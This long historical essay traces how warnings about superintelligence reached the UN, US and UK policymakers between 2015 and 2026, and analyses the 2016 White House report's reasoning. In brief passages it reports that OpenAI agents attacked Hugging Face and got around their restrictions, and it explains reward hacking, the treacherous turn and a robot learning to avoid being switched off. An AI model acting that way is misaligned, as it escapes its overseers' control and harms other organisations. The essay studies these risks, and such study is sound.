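Bostrom and Tegmark put the case to diplomats in person on 7 October 2015, at the UN's headquarters in New York. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *AI safety at the United Nations* that they were invited to speak about how to avoid the risks of AI. The meeting, organised by UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice, and Georgia's mission to the UN, was mostly about national plans for handling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Georgia was the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's help and wanted others to follow.

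Bostrom told the delegates that humanity had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, and that the biggest dangers of this century would come from new technology. "All the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category," he said, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015).

The hosts drew a different lesson from the meeting, which 130 people from more than 65 countries attended. In its account, *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), UNICRI warned that AI and robots might appeal to terrorists, especially as a way of delivering dangerous materials. This is a real danger, but it is almost the reverse of the alignment problem, because a drone that carries radioactive material where a terrorist sends it is doing what its user wants.

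UNICRI started a programme on AI and robotics in 2015 and chose The Hague for a centre on the subject. Irakli Beridze, who worked on the programme, described it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in November 2016. In one of his slides, from *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (2016), he asked whether AI is "An Existential Risk?" The slides also describe a drone carrying radioactive material that landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, drones that flew over French nuclear plants at night, and ways AI might predict epidemics or help small farmers find buyers.

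The centre's stated purpose was to improve understanding of AI's risks and benefits, partly by training journalists and briefing policymakers. Bostrom and Tegmark had therefore gained a hearing at the UN, and the UN afterwards had a centre that covered their subject. But the officials in charge of it worked on crime and weapons, and understandably paid most attention to those.

### Asilomar and the governors

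In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its second large conference, at Asilomar. This time it discussed superintelligence openly, and published a video of a panel on the subject that included Bostrom, Russell, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The participants also voted on a list of principles for AI, and the institute kept those that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Twenty-three survived, including these:

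| Principle | Main demand |
|---|---|
| Race avoidance (5) | "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" |
| Value alignment (10) | Designers should ensure that the "goals and behaviors" of highly autonomous systems "align with human values throughout their operation" |
| Capability caution (19) | "We should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" |
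| Recursive self-improvement (22) | Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures" |
| Common good (23) | Superintelligence should be "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization" |

The 2017 Asilomar principles included the strategic argument, which the open letter two years earlier had left out. The principle on races addresses the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the one on the common good rules out developing superintelligence for the benefit of a single company or country. But the principles don't include a way to check whether a company is complying, or a penalty if it isn't. Nobody knew how to guarantee alignment in 2017, so a developer who took the tenth principle literally could not have built a highly autonomous system. In August 2018 California's legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution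 that created no legal duties.

On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. He gave them a version of the alignment argument, in which an AI with the goal of increasing the value of a share portfolio might buy shares in arms manufacturers, bet against consumer companies and start a war.

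Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised that Musk wanted regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. He asked what rules policymakers could write beyond telling companies to slow down. Musk answered that a government agency should first learn about the technology and then regulate it.

Ducey's question was reasonable, and the people who had brought the argument to officials were not well prepared to answer it. They had spent three years persuading researchers that the problem was worth studying, and had written mostly for them. Musk replied by proposing an agency to study AI. This was more modest than his warning, since such an agency would be useful even if he was wrong about the end of civilisation.

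### What the money explains

Sociologists have asked how a small group gained so much influence. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the people concerned about catastrophic AI as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four activities that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, takes career advice from the same movement, joins a company that builds language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the movement's forums.

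Philanthropy pays for much of this. Ahmed and her colleagues focus most on the FTX Future Fund, which gave out money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022 and closed when his exchange collapsed that year. They believe that the community's members now have a lasting voice in the debate through their positions in companies, universities and policy organisations, and that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to them for solutions.

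The 2015 grants fit this description fairly well. GiveWell disclosed that one of its analysts who took part in the decision was a friend and former colleague of Dewey, who helped administer the grants. Two other analysts shared a house with the head of MIRI, which had submitted two proposals. An official who read Bostrom, the open letter, Musk's warnings and a paper from Cambridge might have thought four separate sources agreed, when the same few people had advised, funded or organised all of them.

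The funders defended the programme as the first to invite mainstream academics into the subject, and they were pleased that the projects differed so much from one another and from earlier work. Government agencies showed little interest in funding this research. Some people in the field also accept part of the criticism. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), some safety researchers listed insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument among their community's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that the field escaped academia's bad habits by building its own institutions, but may have lost some of academia's strengths as well.

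Funding does much more to explain how the argument spread than whether it is sound. It can't easily explain why LeCun and Etzioni signed a request for research in 2015, since neither belonged to the community and Musk hadn't yet announced his gift. Their signatures, however, are evidence only that they supported such research. Influence is also hard to measure once a government has heard from all sides. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, noted that a US Senate working group's plan for AI had a section on guarding against risks, while headlines focused on the group's enthusiasm for innovation.

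### The letter of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

| | 2015 letter | 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Researchers, entrepreneurs, philosophers and thousands of others | Employees of companies building frontier AI |
| Signatures | Over 70 at release, 11,251 eventually | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August |
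| Danger | "Potential pitfalls" | AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems |
| Competition | Not mentioned | Keeps any company or country from slowing down alone |
| Request | More research | American support for an international effort to develop the tools to pace automated AI development |

The 2026 signatories combined the two arguments that the 2015 drafters had separated. They feared losing control of the systems, and they thought rivalry kept anyone from taking the time to prevent that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back.

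Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough count from the first evening, when the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. He thought xAI, Musk's company, was conspicuously absent. About a quarter of the first day's signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by a user called akrolsmir (2026).

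These people knew the technology far better than most of the 2015 signatories could have, and they were asking for something that might cost their employers money. But they were a small minority of the staff, and nearly half worked for one company.

The organisers had again chosen mild words to attract more signatories. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had signed in 2015, called the new letter "softpedaling". He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI agents that break into other companies, while many signatories meant machines that could wipe out humanity. He wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at more than 90 per cent. If experts disagreed similarly about a bridge's safety, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because people with very different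 estimates of the danger could all support preparing for it.

Journalists again overstated the request. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), is wrong because the signatories wanted the means to slow down in case they ever needed to. The Decoder pointed out that they had not asked for a stop or a pause.

Some officials soon went further than the letter. On 4 September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the companies in a letter of their own that coordinated efforts to pace AI were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (New York State Assembly, 2026). Nine years earlier, Ducey had doubted that policymakers could usefully tell companies to slow down. The lawmakers called the AI systems' recent behaviour a "warning shot", so the attack on Hugging Face may have persuaded them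 more than any letter did.

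## What the United States government concluded in 2016

On 3 May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of public workshops on AI and a new subcommittee of federal officials to follow the field. By the time the subcommittee published its conclusions on 12 October, officials had received research proposals from Bostrom's institute and complaints that doomsday scenarios had no place in serious policy. They decided that worries about superintelligence should have very little effect on what the government did next.

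### Five workshops and 161 replies

The office held five workshops between 24 May and 7 July, and more than 2,000 people came. The one on safety took place on 28 June at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Dario Amodei spoke there, and several other speakers cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he and his co-authors had released that month.

Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science, told the Pittsburgh workshop that AI systems were too opaque for anyone to foresee all their mistakes. He thought the best protection was extensive testing, and that developers should make a long list of things that could go wrong and write a specialised test for each. As an example of what such tests might catch, officials later cited a program that captioned most photographs accurately but labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla".

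The day before that workshop, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) invited the public to comment on eleven topics. Safety and control was third on the list, after law and the public good. People had until 22 July and could write no more than 2,000 words. The office received 161 replies, which two officials, Felten and Lyons (2016), released in September.

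Many replies had nothing to do with superintelligence. In the collection that the Office of Science and Technology Policy published, the American College of Radiology asks for medical scans that developers could use without identifying patients. Several of the organisations that had argued about superintelligence since 2014 also replied, and had to say what they wanted the government to do.

### What the organisations asked for

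Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also on Amodei and colleagues' list. The other two were interruptibility (the off-switch problem) and value learning (inferring what people want from what they do). All four are alignment problems that a machine learning laboratory could have started working on that summer.

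| Organisation | View of the long-term danger | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Research could address it now | Work on the four topics |
| MIRI | Advanced systems may pursue the goals they have "all too well" | Basic research on safety, cooperation between developers, no broad regulation |
| OpenAI | Systems will eventually need to understand and share their users' values | Public money for this research before serious problems occur |
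| AAAI | Most researchers doubt the prospect of superintelligence | A new discipline of AI safety engineering, and laws for particular uses of AI |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Fears of "rogue AI" misunderstand the technology | Basic research on safety and bias, no broad regulation |
| Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank | A runaway AI may not even be possible | Moderate language and regulatory restraint |

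The AAAI's position had changed somewhat since its 2009 panel. It still complained that Bostrom's book and prominent people outside the field had given the public a false idea of the threat, but it called research on making AI safer and more robust urgent. It also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep up with them. Its example was high-speed financial trading, where firms already competed to decide as fast as possible.

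The Chamber of Commerce, which represented more than three million businesses, thought that people feared rogue AI because they expected machines to become sentient and develop a will of their own. In his own reply, Nate Soares of MIRI described a different danger, that a machine would pursue a goal its makers had stated badly. He wrote that researchers' worries had little to do with films in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels.

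Concern about general AI extended beyond the institutes that studied it. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that it had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Huw Price of Cambridge recalled I. J. Good's attempt to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead.

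MIRI came closest to raising the strategic argument. Soares wanted policymakers to give developers incentives to cooperate, perhaps across companies and countries, so they would not race. He still recommended against broad regulation because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and the technology could soon save lives.

MIRI agreed with the Chamber and the Niskanen Center on regulation. The Niskanen Center quoted with approval the Future of Life Institute's view that managing AI well meant supporting safety research, not slowing the technology. Officials could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone was asking them to restrict AI research. But only people who knew and cared about the request had replied, and many of them worked for organisations with a commercial interest in the answer.

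### What officials wrote about general AI

The new subcommittee, which Felten co-chaired, produced *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Most of the report covered subjects such as self-driving cars, drones, jobs and biased software in the courts, with about a page on general AI.

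The council saw a "broad chasm" between the narrow AI of 2016 and general AI. It accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the government's chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were very unlikely to match broad human intelligence within 20 years.

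The council also summarised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which, at worst, people would lose control of their destiny or become extinct. A footnote called it "far from certain" that such an explosion was likely or even possible, and added that machine intelligence might keep growing gradually after it passed the human level.

The summary was fair, but it didn't explain why the machines would do harm. The council discussed badly specified goals about 25 pages later, where it quoted all five of the cleaning robot's problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It presented extinction as speculation, without a cause, and didn't connect it to engineering problems such as the robot putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The passage on general AI also didn't consider whether one company or country might use a lead to dominate the rest.

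The council cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasts, which had found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. That finding is a reason to distrust both early dates for general AI and the council's own forecast of "at least decades".

Holdren and Smith's covering letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. That is hard to reconcile with the only survey of dates the council described, Müller and Bostrom's. A straight line between the survey's median dates for a 10 and a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI gives a chance of about 41 per cent by 2036, when the 20 years end. Officials had good reason to prefer a lower figure, given who had answered the survey, but they did not explain why it should be low enough to count as "very unlikely".

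### Why the policies were supposed to be the same

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It didn't rest this on the concerns being foolish. It argued that for the near to medium term, the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether the fears were justified or not. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. General AI is decades away, so the government does not have to control it yet.
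2. The best preparation for speculative risks is to deal with the milder ones that already exist, such as failures of security, privacy and safety.
3. The government should also pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
4. It should watch for signs that general AI is approaching, so that it can change course in time.
5. All this is worth doing even if superintelligence never arrives.
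6. So officials can choose their policies now without deciding who is right about superintelligence.

The argument is clever because it lets people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe agree on what to do. The replies to the request for information support it. MIRI took the danger as seriously as anyone, and it asked for research funding and no broad regulation, which is close to what the government would have done anyway.

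Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone that the council could watch for. One was success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine housework as well as a person. Another was a single method that could replace several specialised ones. The third was progress on particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another faster. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

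The council told the subcommittee to monitor such milestones at home and abroad and to report regularly to senior officials. It also asked companies to keep the government informed, including about milestones they expected to reach soon.

### Where the argument gives way

The argument needs enough warning, and it needs present safety work to be useful later. These two conditions can partly make up for each other. Suppose it would take 20 years to prepare for superintelligence from nothing, and that ordinary safety work has already done some of this by the time the warning comes. The government then needs enough warning to do the rest:

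| Share of preparation that ordinary safety work provides | Warning needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 years |
| 70% | 6 years |
| 50% | 10 years |
| 10% | 18 years |

The organisations that replied in July disagreed about the first column. The AAAI wrote that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system, so engineers could learn from aircraft and power plants. If so, nearly all present safety work also applies to superintelligence. Andrew Critch of MIRI thought that superintelligence would need a different approach. Machine learning researchers tended to build something and see what happened, while people in computer security spent much of their time trying to break their own systems. He wanted a theory that could predict what a superintelligent machine would do before anyone switched it on, even for a test.

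Moore's long list of tests, for example, may carry over only in part. It could catch a program that insults people in photographs but would be much less useful against Bostrom's treacherous turn. The council did recommend building a mature field of AI safety engineering, as the AAAI had asked, and such a field might eventually have taken up Critch's problem too.

The milestones that were meant to give warning came sooner, and in a different order, than the housework example might suggest. In 2020, GPT-3 could do tasks it had not been specifically trained for, and by the middle of the decade one kind of language model could translate, write poetry and program. Household robots advanced more slowly. If GPT-3 counts as the transfer-learning milestone, the warning came four years after the council's report, and another six years had passed by 2026. A government waiting for the milestones should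 therefore have reconsidered its policy some time ago, although this doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

Officials could also miss a milestone, or see it and do nothing. The council admitted that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive, but only encouraged companies to share what they knew. The administration that set up the monitoring had just a hundred days left in office.

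Even if both conditions hold, two steps in the council's reasoning are weaker than they look. Research funding is sensible whether the danger is large or small, but the right amount depends on how large the danger is. An official who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 should be willing to spend about a thousand times as much to remove it as one who thinks it is 1 in 10,000.

Whether some policies are wise also depends on whether superintelligence is a danger. The council wanted a steady increase in spending on AI research, and it quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it. Faster progress is good if superintelligence is not a danger, but it leaves less time to prepare if it is. This conflict mattered less in 2016 than it might have, because the federal government spent only about $1.1 billion a year on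 unclassified AI research and expected private companies to do most of the work. But the more a government does to speed up AI, the harder it is to claim that its policy suits both possibilities.

### What readers made of it

MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable. It was pleased that the White House had discussed the subject in substance and endorsed research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI had asked for research and not for restrictions, and the council had agreed with it on both, even though officials had just said that MIRI's main concern should hardly affect policy.

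The council had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, disagreed with the comparison. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) compared AI instead to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were underestimating AI and did not want to alarm the public.

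Hibbard worried about power as well as intelligence. Human brains are all roughly similar, he argued, but artificial ones could differ as much as ships and buildings do. If wealth depends on intelligence, and people can buy intelligence by paying for a bigger artificial brain, the richest would keep pulling ahead. Eventually everyone else would be unable to follow the discussions that decide policy. In this version of the strategic argument, the advantage builds up through ordinary purchases, with no sudden takeoff.

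Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. The council had recommended openness mainly for government data and for systems that state and local authorities bought with federal grants. Hibbard acknowledged that publishing designs could help criminals, but answered that governments should search for dangerous AI systems as they do for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He also argued that respectable companies should not be trusted automatically, because Volkswagen had used secret software to hide its cheating on emissions tests.

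Hibbard's proposal is a counterexample to the claim that the policies were the same. A duty to disclose every advanced system would be expensive and intrusive if AI were only another useful technology like the mobile phone, but it would give officials the information they needed to notice a milestone if AI might surpass people. However, Bostrom had warned that openness could make a race to develop AI closer, and Hibbard did not address that problem.

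### What survived in the research plan

The White House released a second document with the main report, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The Computing Community Consortium (2016), which represents American computing researchers and had co-hosted one of the workshops, noted that the plan got less press than the report. The plan mattered more to anyone seeking a grant, because it set the priorities for federally funded research.

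A separate task force wrote the plan. One of its two chairs was Jason Matheny of IARPA, formerly of Bostrom's institute. The task force concentrated on work that industry was unlikely to fund, and set out seven strategies:

- long-term investment in AI research
- collaboration between people and AI
- ethical, legal and social effects
- safety and security
- shared data for training and testing
- standards and benchmarks
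- the supply of researchers

The task force adopted much of the alignment argument. It wanted methods for designing systems that "align with ethical, legal, and societal goals", and it wanted assurance that systems would operate safely before they were widely used. Its safety strategy went further than the main report by treating long-term safety and value alignment as a research topic. The task force considered software that might one day rewrite itself, and asked for ways to infer users' values and to keep a system's values stable as the system changed.

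The government took up value learning, one of the four topics from Bostrom's institute, while telling the public that superintelligence should hardly affect policy. The two positions were consistent because the council's argument included research on longer-term capabilities. The task force did not say how much money safety should get, but recommended that agencies first develop a framework for identifying opportunities and coordinating their spending.

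The strategic argument is much less evident in the government's reports. The task force wanted the United States to "remain a world leader in AI", and the main report had recommended watching progress abroad. Both treat a lead as something for a country to keep, with no discussion of what would happen if that lead became decisive.

### The president and the Senate

Barack Obama said in an interview with *Wired* that autumn that he thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats to security. As MIRI reported, he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren would be able to work out what to do.

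Obama made the council's argument in plainer words, and it has the same weakness. Of the two conditions, he relied almost entirely on the assumption that the warning would last long enough for another generation to deal with it.

On 30 November, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, a Senate subcommittee led by Ted Cruz held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The witnesses included Moore, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Senators brought up Musk's warning about AI, but Cruz was concerned in his opening statement that the United States might lose its leadership in AI to China or Russia, with grave results for national security. He was describing advantage in the ordinary sense, which later national-security commissions adopted.

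### The accord of September 2026

Ten years later, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

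Between 2016 and 2026, the government's view of the subject changed much more than its methods. In 2016 officials asked companies to say when a milestone was near, and in 2026 the president asked them to accept an auditor. Both requests depended on the companies' goodwill. The accord is still an improvement if the companies keep to it, because an auditor could learn far more than officials would from occasional updates.

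The council's old argument would be hard to use in support of the accord. In 2016 nobody at the workshops had a system that might need to be stopped, so a government could put off deciding whether it would ever stop one. By the time of the signing, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after its agents got around their restrictions. Whether a company should resume training, and who should decide, depend on whether the fears are justified.

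## What British and European institutions concluded, 2016 to 2019

In the spring of 2016, while the White House was planning its workshops, a committee of British MPs began asking much the same questions. It did so partly out of frustration, because it had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government could not produce one.

### The hearing of 24 May 2016

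Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened the first hearing with Musk's remark about "summoning the demon". She contrasted it with the view that general AI was decades away and asked Nick Jennings, a computer scientist speaking for the Royal Society, which was more realistic. He answered that general AI was "an extremely long way away" (*Oral evidence*, 2016).

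Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, apologised and then asked what he called the "Terminator" question. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by anything like that in their lifetime. Philip Nelson, who chaired the research councils' joint body, would not rule it out, but thought good regulation would prevent it.

Jim Dowd, another Labour MP, came much closer to the alignment argument without using its vocabulary. He asked how anyone could ensure that a system that learns and adapts was learning what its makers intended. Stephen Muggleton, who represented the AAAI, said engineers needed a way to find the exact point of failure and retrain the system. Jennings admitted that they could prove certain things about fixed software but did not know in general how to do so for software that keeps changing. That admission matters more to Bostrom's case than the witnesses' remarks about *Terminator*,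 because it concerns an existing gap in knowledge.

Dowd also asked whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Nelson replied that a research council had replaced Asimov's laws with five principles of its own.

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute appeared on the second panel. He said that, across several surveys, the average expert gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists. Even so, his figures were hard to reconcile with Jennings's assurance, since an MP aged 40 in 2016 could reasonably expect to be alive in 2055, and the average expert thought human-level AI more likely than not by then. The members didn't ask either man to explain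 the difference.

When Blackwood asked what legislators should do now, Cotton-Barratt said it was too early to answer the long-term questions definitively, and that Parliament shouldn't try. He added that rules tend to last, so MPs should check that the ones they made for present systems would still work if capabilities rose sharply.

A medical example shows what he meant. Suppose the law requires a doctor to approve every scan that an AI system reads, and each approval takes two minutes. One doctor can approve 240 scans in an eight-hour day. If the system improves until the hospital wants 10,000 scans read each day, the hospital will need 42 doctors who do nothing but approve scans, and they will be under pressure to approve without looking. The same rule would then no longer provide much supervision.

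Cotton-Barratt suggested meaningfully consulting a human whenever a decision is important enough, a principle that might last longer. This is sensible, but a similar problem arises if the number of important decisions grows too.

Chris Green, a Conservative, brought up "value alignment" by name and asked how anyone would design it. Cotton-Barratt said this was the key question for many people concerned about the long term, and that they were still drawing up research agendas. At the end, he told the committee that making machines act in line with human interests might turn out to be easy or hard, and that reasonable people held both views. His point was that the government shouldn't assume it was easy.

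Nobody at the hearing raised the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage. When the members asked whether Britain was falling behind, they meant in sales and investment. Nelson worried about South Korea, which had spent $100 million a year on robotics for a decade, and Japan, which had just put $350 million into robots that assist people.

### What reached the Commons report

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee received 67 written submissions and published its conclusions in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on 12 October, the same day the White House published its own. The report has one paragraph on general AI. In it, the MPs noted a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all, and quoted the warning by Hawking, Russell and others against dismissing it as science fiction, but did not say whether they agreed.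 Tania Mathias, who had replaced Blackwood as chair, was a little more definite in a press notice, WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), saying AI had "some way to go" before it resembled anything in *Star Wars*.

The chapter on ethics and law is mostly about four problems:

| Problem | One of the committee's examples | Relevance to a misaligned superintelligence |
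|---|---|---|
| Verification | Systems that go on learning after release | High: nobody could be sure what it would do |
| Transparency | A move by AlphaGo so odd that commentators thought the program had malfunctioned | High, provided its explanations were honest |
| Bias | Software trained mostly on photos of white people, which is worse at recognising everyone else | Low: better training data might fix it |
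| Liability | A driverless car that causes one harm to avoid another | None, if the disaster left nobody able to claim |

Cotton-Barratt appears several times in this chapter, on transparency, patient records and the strength of British research, but the chapter leaves out his forecasts and his advice about rules that could still work after a jump in capabilities.

The committee's report did include the alignment argument, under the heading of verification. It cited the paper by Amodei and colleagues on the cleaning robot, and said that Google DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch". The Future of Humanity Institute was pleased by this mention because one of the academics was its own Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the race model.

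The research, by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, deals with how interruptions affect what a robot learns. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a day's work outdoors and 6 for a day indoors, but it rains on half the days and its owners have to switch it off and carry it inside. It learns that going out is worth only 5 points on average, so it stays in, even though its owners don't want it to. Armstrong and Orseau worked out how to make some learning systems value each action as if the interruptions would not happen. The robot then still values outdoor work at 10 and has no reason to learn to avoid being stopped. An MP who read the committee's two sentences about this would have correctly taken it for a useful piece of software testing, but would not have learned that one of its inventors worried about human extinction.

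The committee thought it too soon for regulations covering the whole field. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Four organisations concerned with existential risk had jointly proposed a similar "Warnock-style" commission: Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge risk centre, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. The name refers to the philosopher Mary Warnock, who led an inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s.

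Warnock was a shrewd choice of precedent. Her committee proposed in 1984 that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. Researchers did not come close to the limit until 2016. Parliament had therefore set a limit decades before anybody could exceed it, which is roughly what people worried about superintelligence hoped for. The analogy is imperfect because nobody could tell when an AI system was becoming dangerous as clearly as an embryologist can count days.

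The MPs wanted their proposed commission to advise on "any regulation required on limits to [AI's] progression". The White House had suggested nothing like this. The remit was wide enough for the commission to consider whether to stop some kinds of AI research altogether, although the MPs had mostly discussed cars, photographs and patient records.

### The government's reply

The government published its response on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, but it never set up the standing commission at the Turing Institute. A written answer from the previous December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had already shown the government's approach. Asked how the White House report was relevant to Britain, a minister pointed to a Royal Society project on machine learning and to the society's work with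 the British Academy on data governance.

The two academies were glad to help. The day after the response, the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expert advice about principles and regulation. But Peter Donnelly, who chaired the machine learning project, said it covered the technology's potential over the next five to ten years. Cotton-Barratt's question, which the government had passed to the academies, was about what might happen after that.

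Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), most of them at Oxford, compared the Commons report with the White House's and a draft from the European Parliament. They thought all three adequately addressed various ethical, social and economic issues, but that none offered an overall political vision or a long-term strategy for a "good AI society". Their criticism was about what kind of society people wanted to build with AI. It differed from Bostrom's, but both criticisms could be made of the committees.

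### "Far more mundane"

In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed its own committee, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. Over nine months its 13 members heard 57 witnesses, read 223 submissions and took a lesson in programming a neural network. The committee wrote in *AI in the UK* (2018) that it had discussed "superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities" but believed that the real risks and opportunities were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

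The first of three reasons for this was that the peers had limited their inquiry almost entirely to narrow AI, because they saw "little to no progress" towards general AI. They cited one submission on this point, from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. They also reported witnesses' complaints that films and newspapers drew attention away from immediate threats and towards those that were "still remote", such as superintelligence. For these complaints they cited the technology writer John Naughton and the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who had criticised Müller and Bostrom's survey for including so few leading experts.

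The third consideration was that enthusiasm for AI had collapsed twice before. The peers recalled the Lighthill report of 1973, which doubted that general-purpose AI could be achieved in the twentieth century, or at all, and the Alvey Programme of the 1980s, a £350 million scheme that failed to make British computing companies more competitive. They expected commercial investment to last this time, but thought "a note of caution" wise.

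The finding was a fair description of AI in 2018, but it had little support as a judgement about superintelligence, because a lack of progress so far is only limited evidence about the next ten years. In June 2018, two months after the report came out, OpenAI published the first of its GPT language models. The peers could hardly have known what would follow from it. But since they recalled that experts were too optimistic in the 1960s, they might also have considered that most experts failed to foresee deep learning.

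The passage on superintelligence comes in a chapter about public understanding, and the peers treated fear of superintelligence mainly as a communication problem, much as the AAAI panel had in 2009. They had some reason to, because Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told them that an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks. Several witnesses also feared that alarming stories could lead the public to reject AI as it had rejected genetically modified crops.

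In November 2017 the peers did meet academics who took the longer view, at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The centre studies the risks and opportunities of AI over the coming decades, and Cotton-Barratt had told MPs it was one of three British centres that led the world on these questions.

The existential-risk institutes' work also influenced how the peers described danger, though the danger in this case was fraud. The report begins with a day in the life of someone surrounded by AI, who receives a convincing fake email, apparently from a partner, asking for bank details. The footnote cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study published that February by Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge risk centre, OpenAI and others.

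Critics quickly noticed the omission. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a comment from a London think tank, asked sarcastically what sort of fantasist would believe that we have anything to fear from superintelligent machines, and named Stephen Hawking, who had died the month before. Hawking's opinion was not much of an argument by itself. A better objection is that the peers compared harms by likelihood alone. A remote chance of a disaster that nobody survives may still deserve some attention, and the peers did not explain why they gave it so little.

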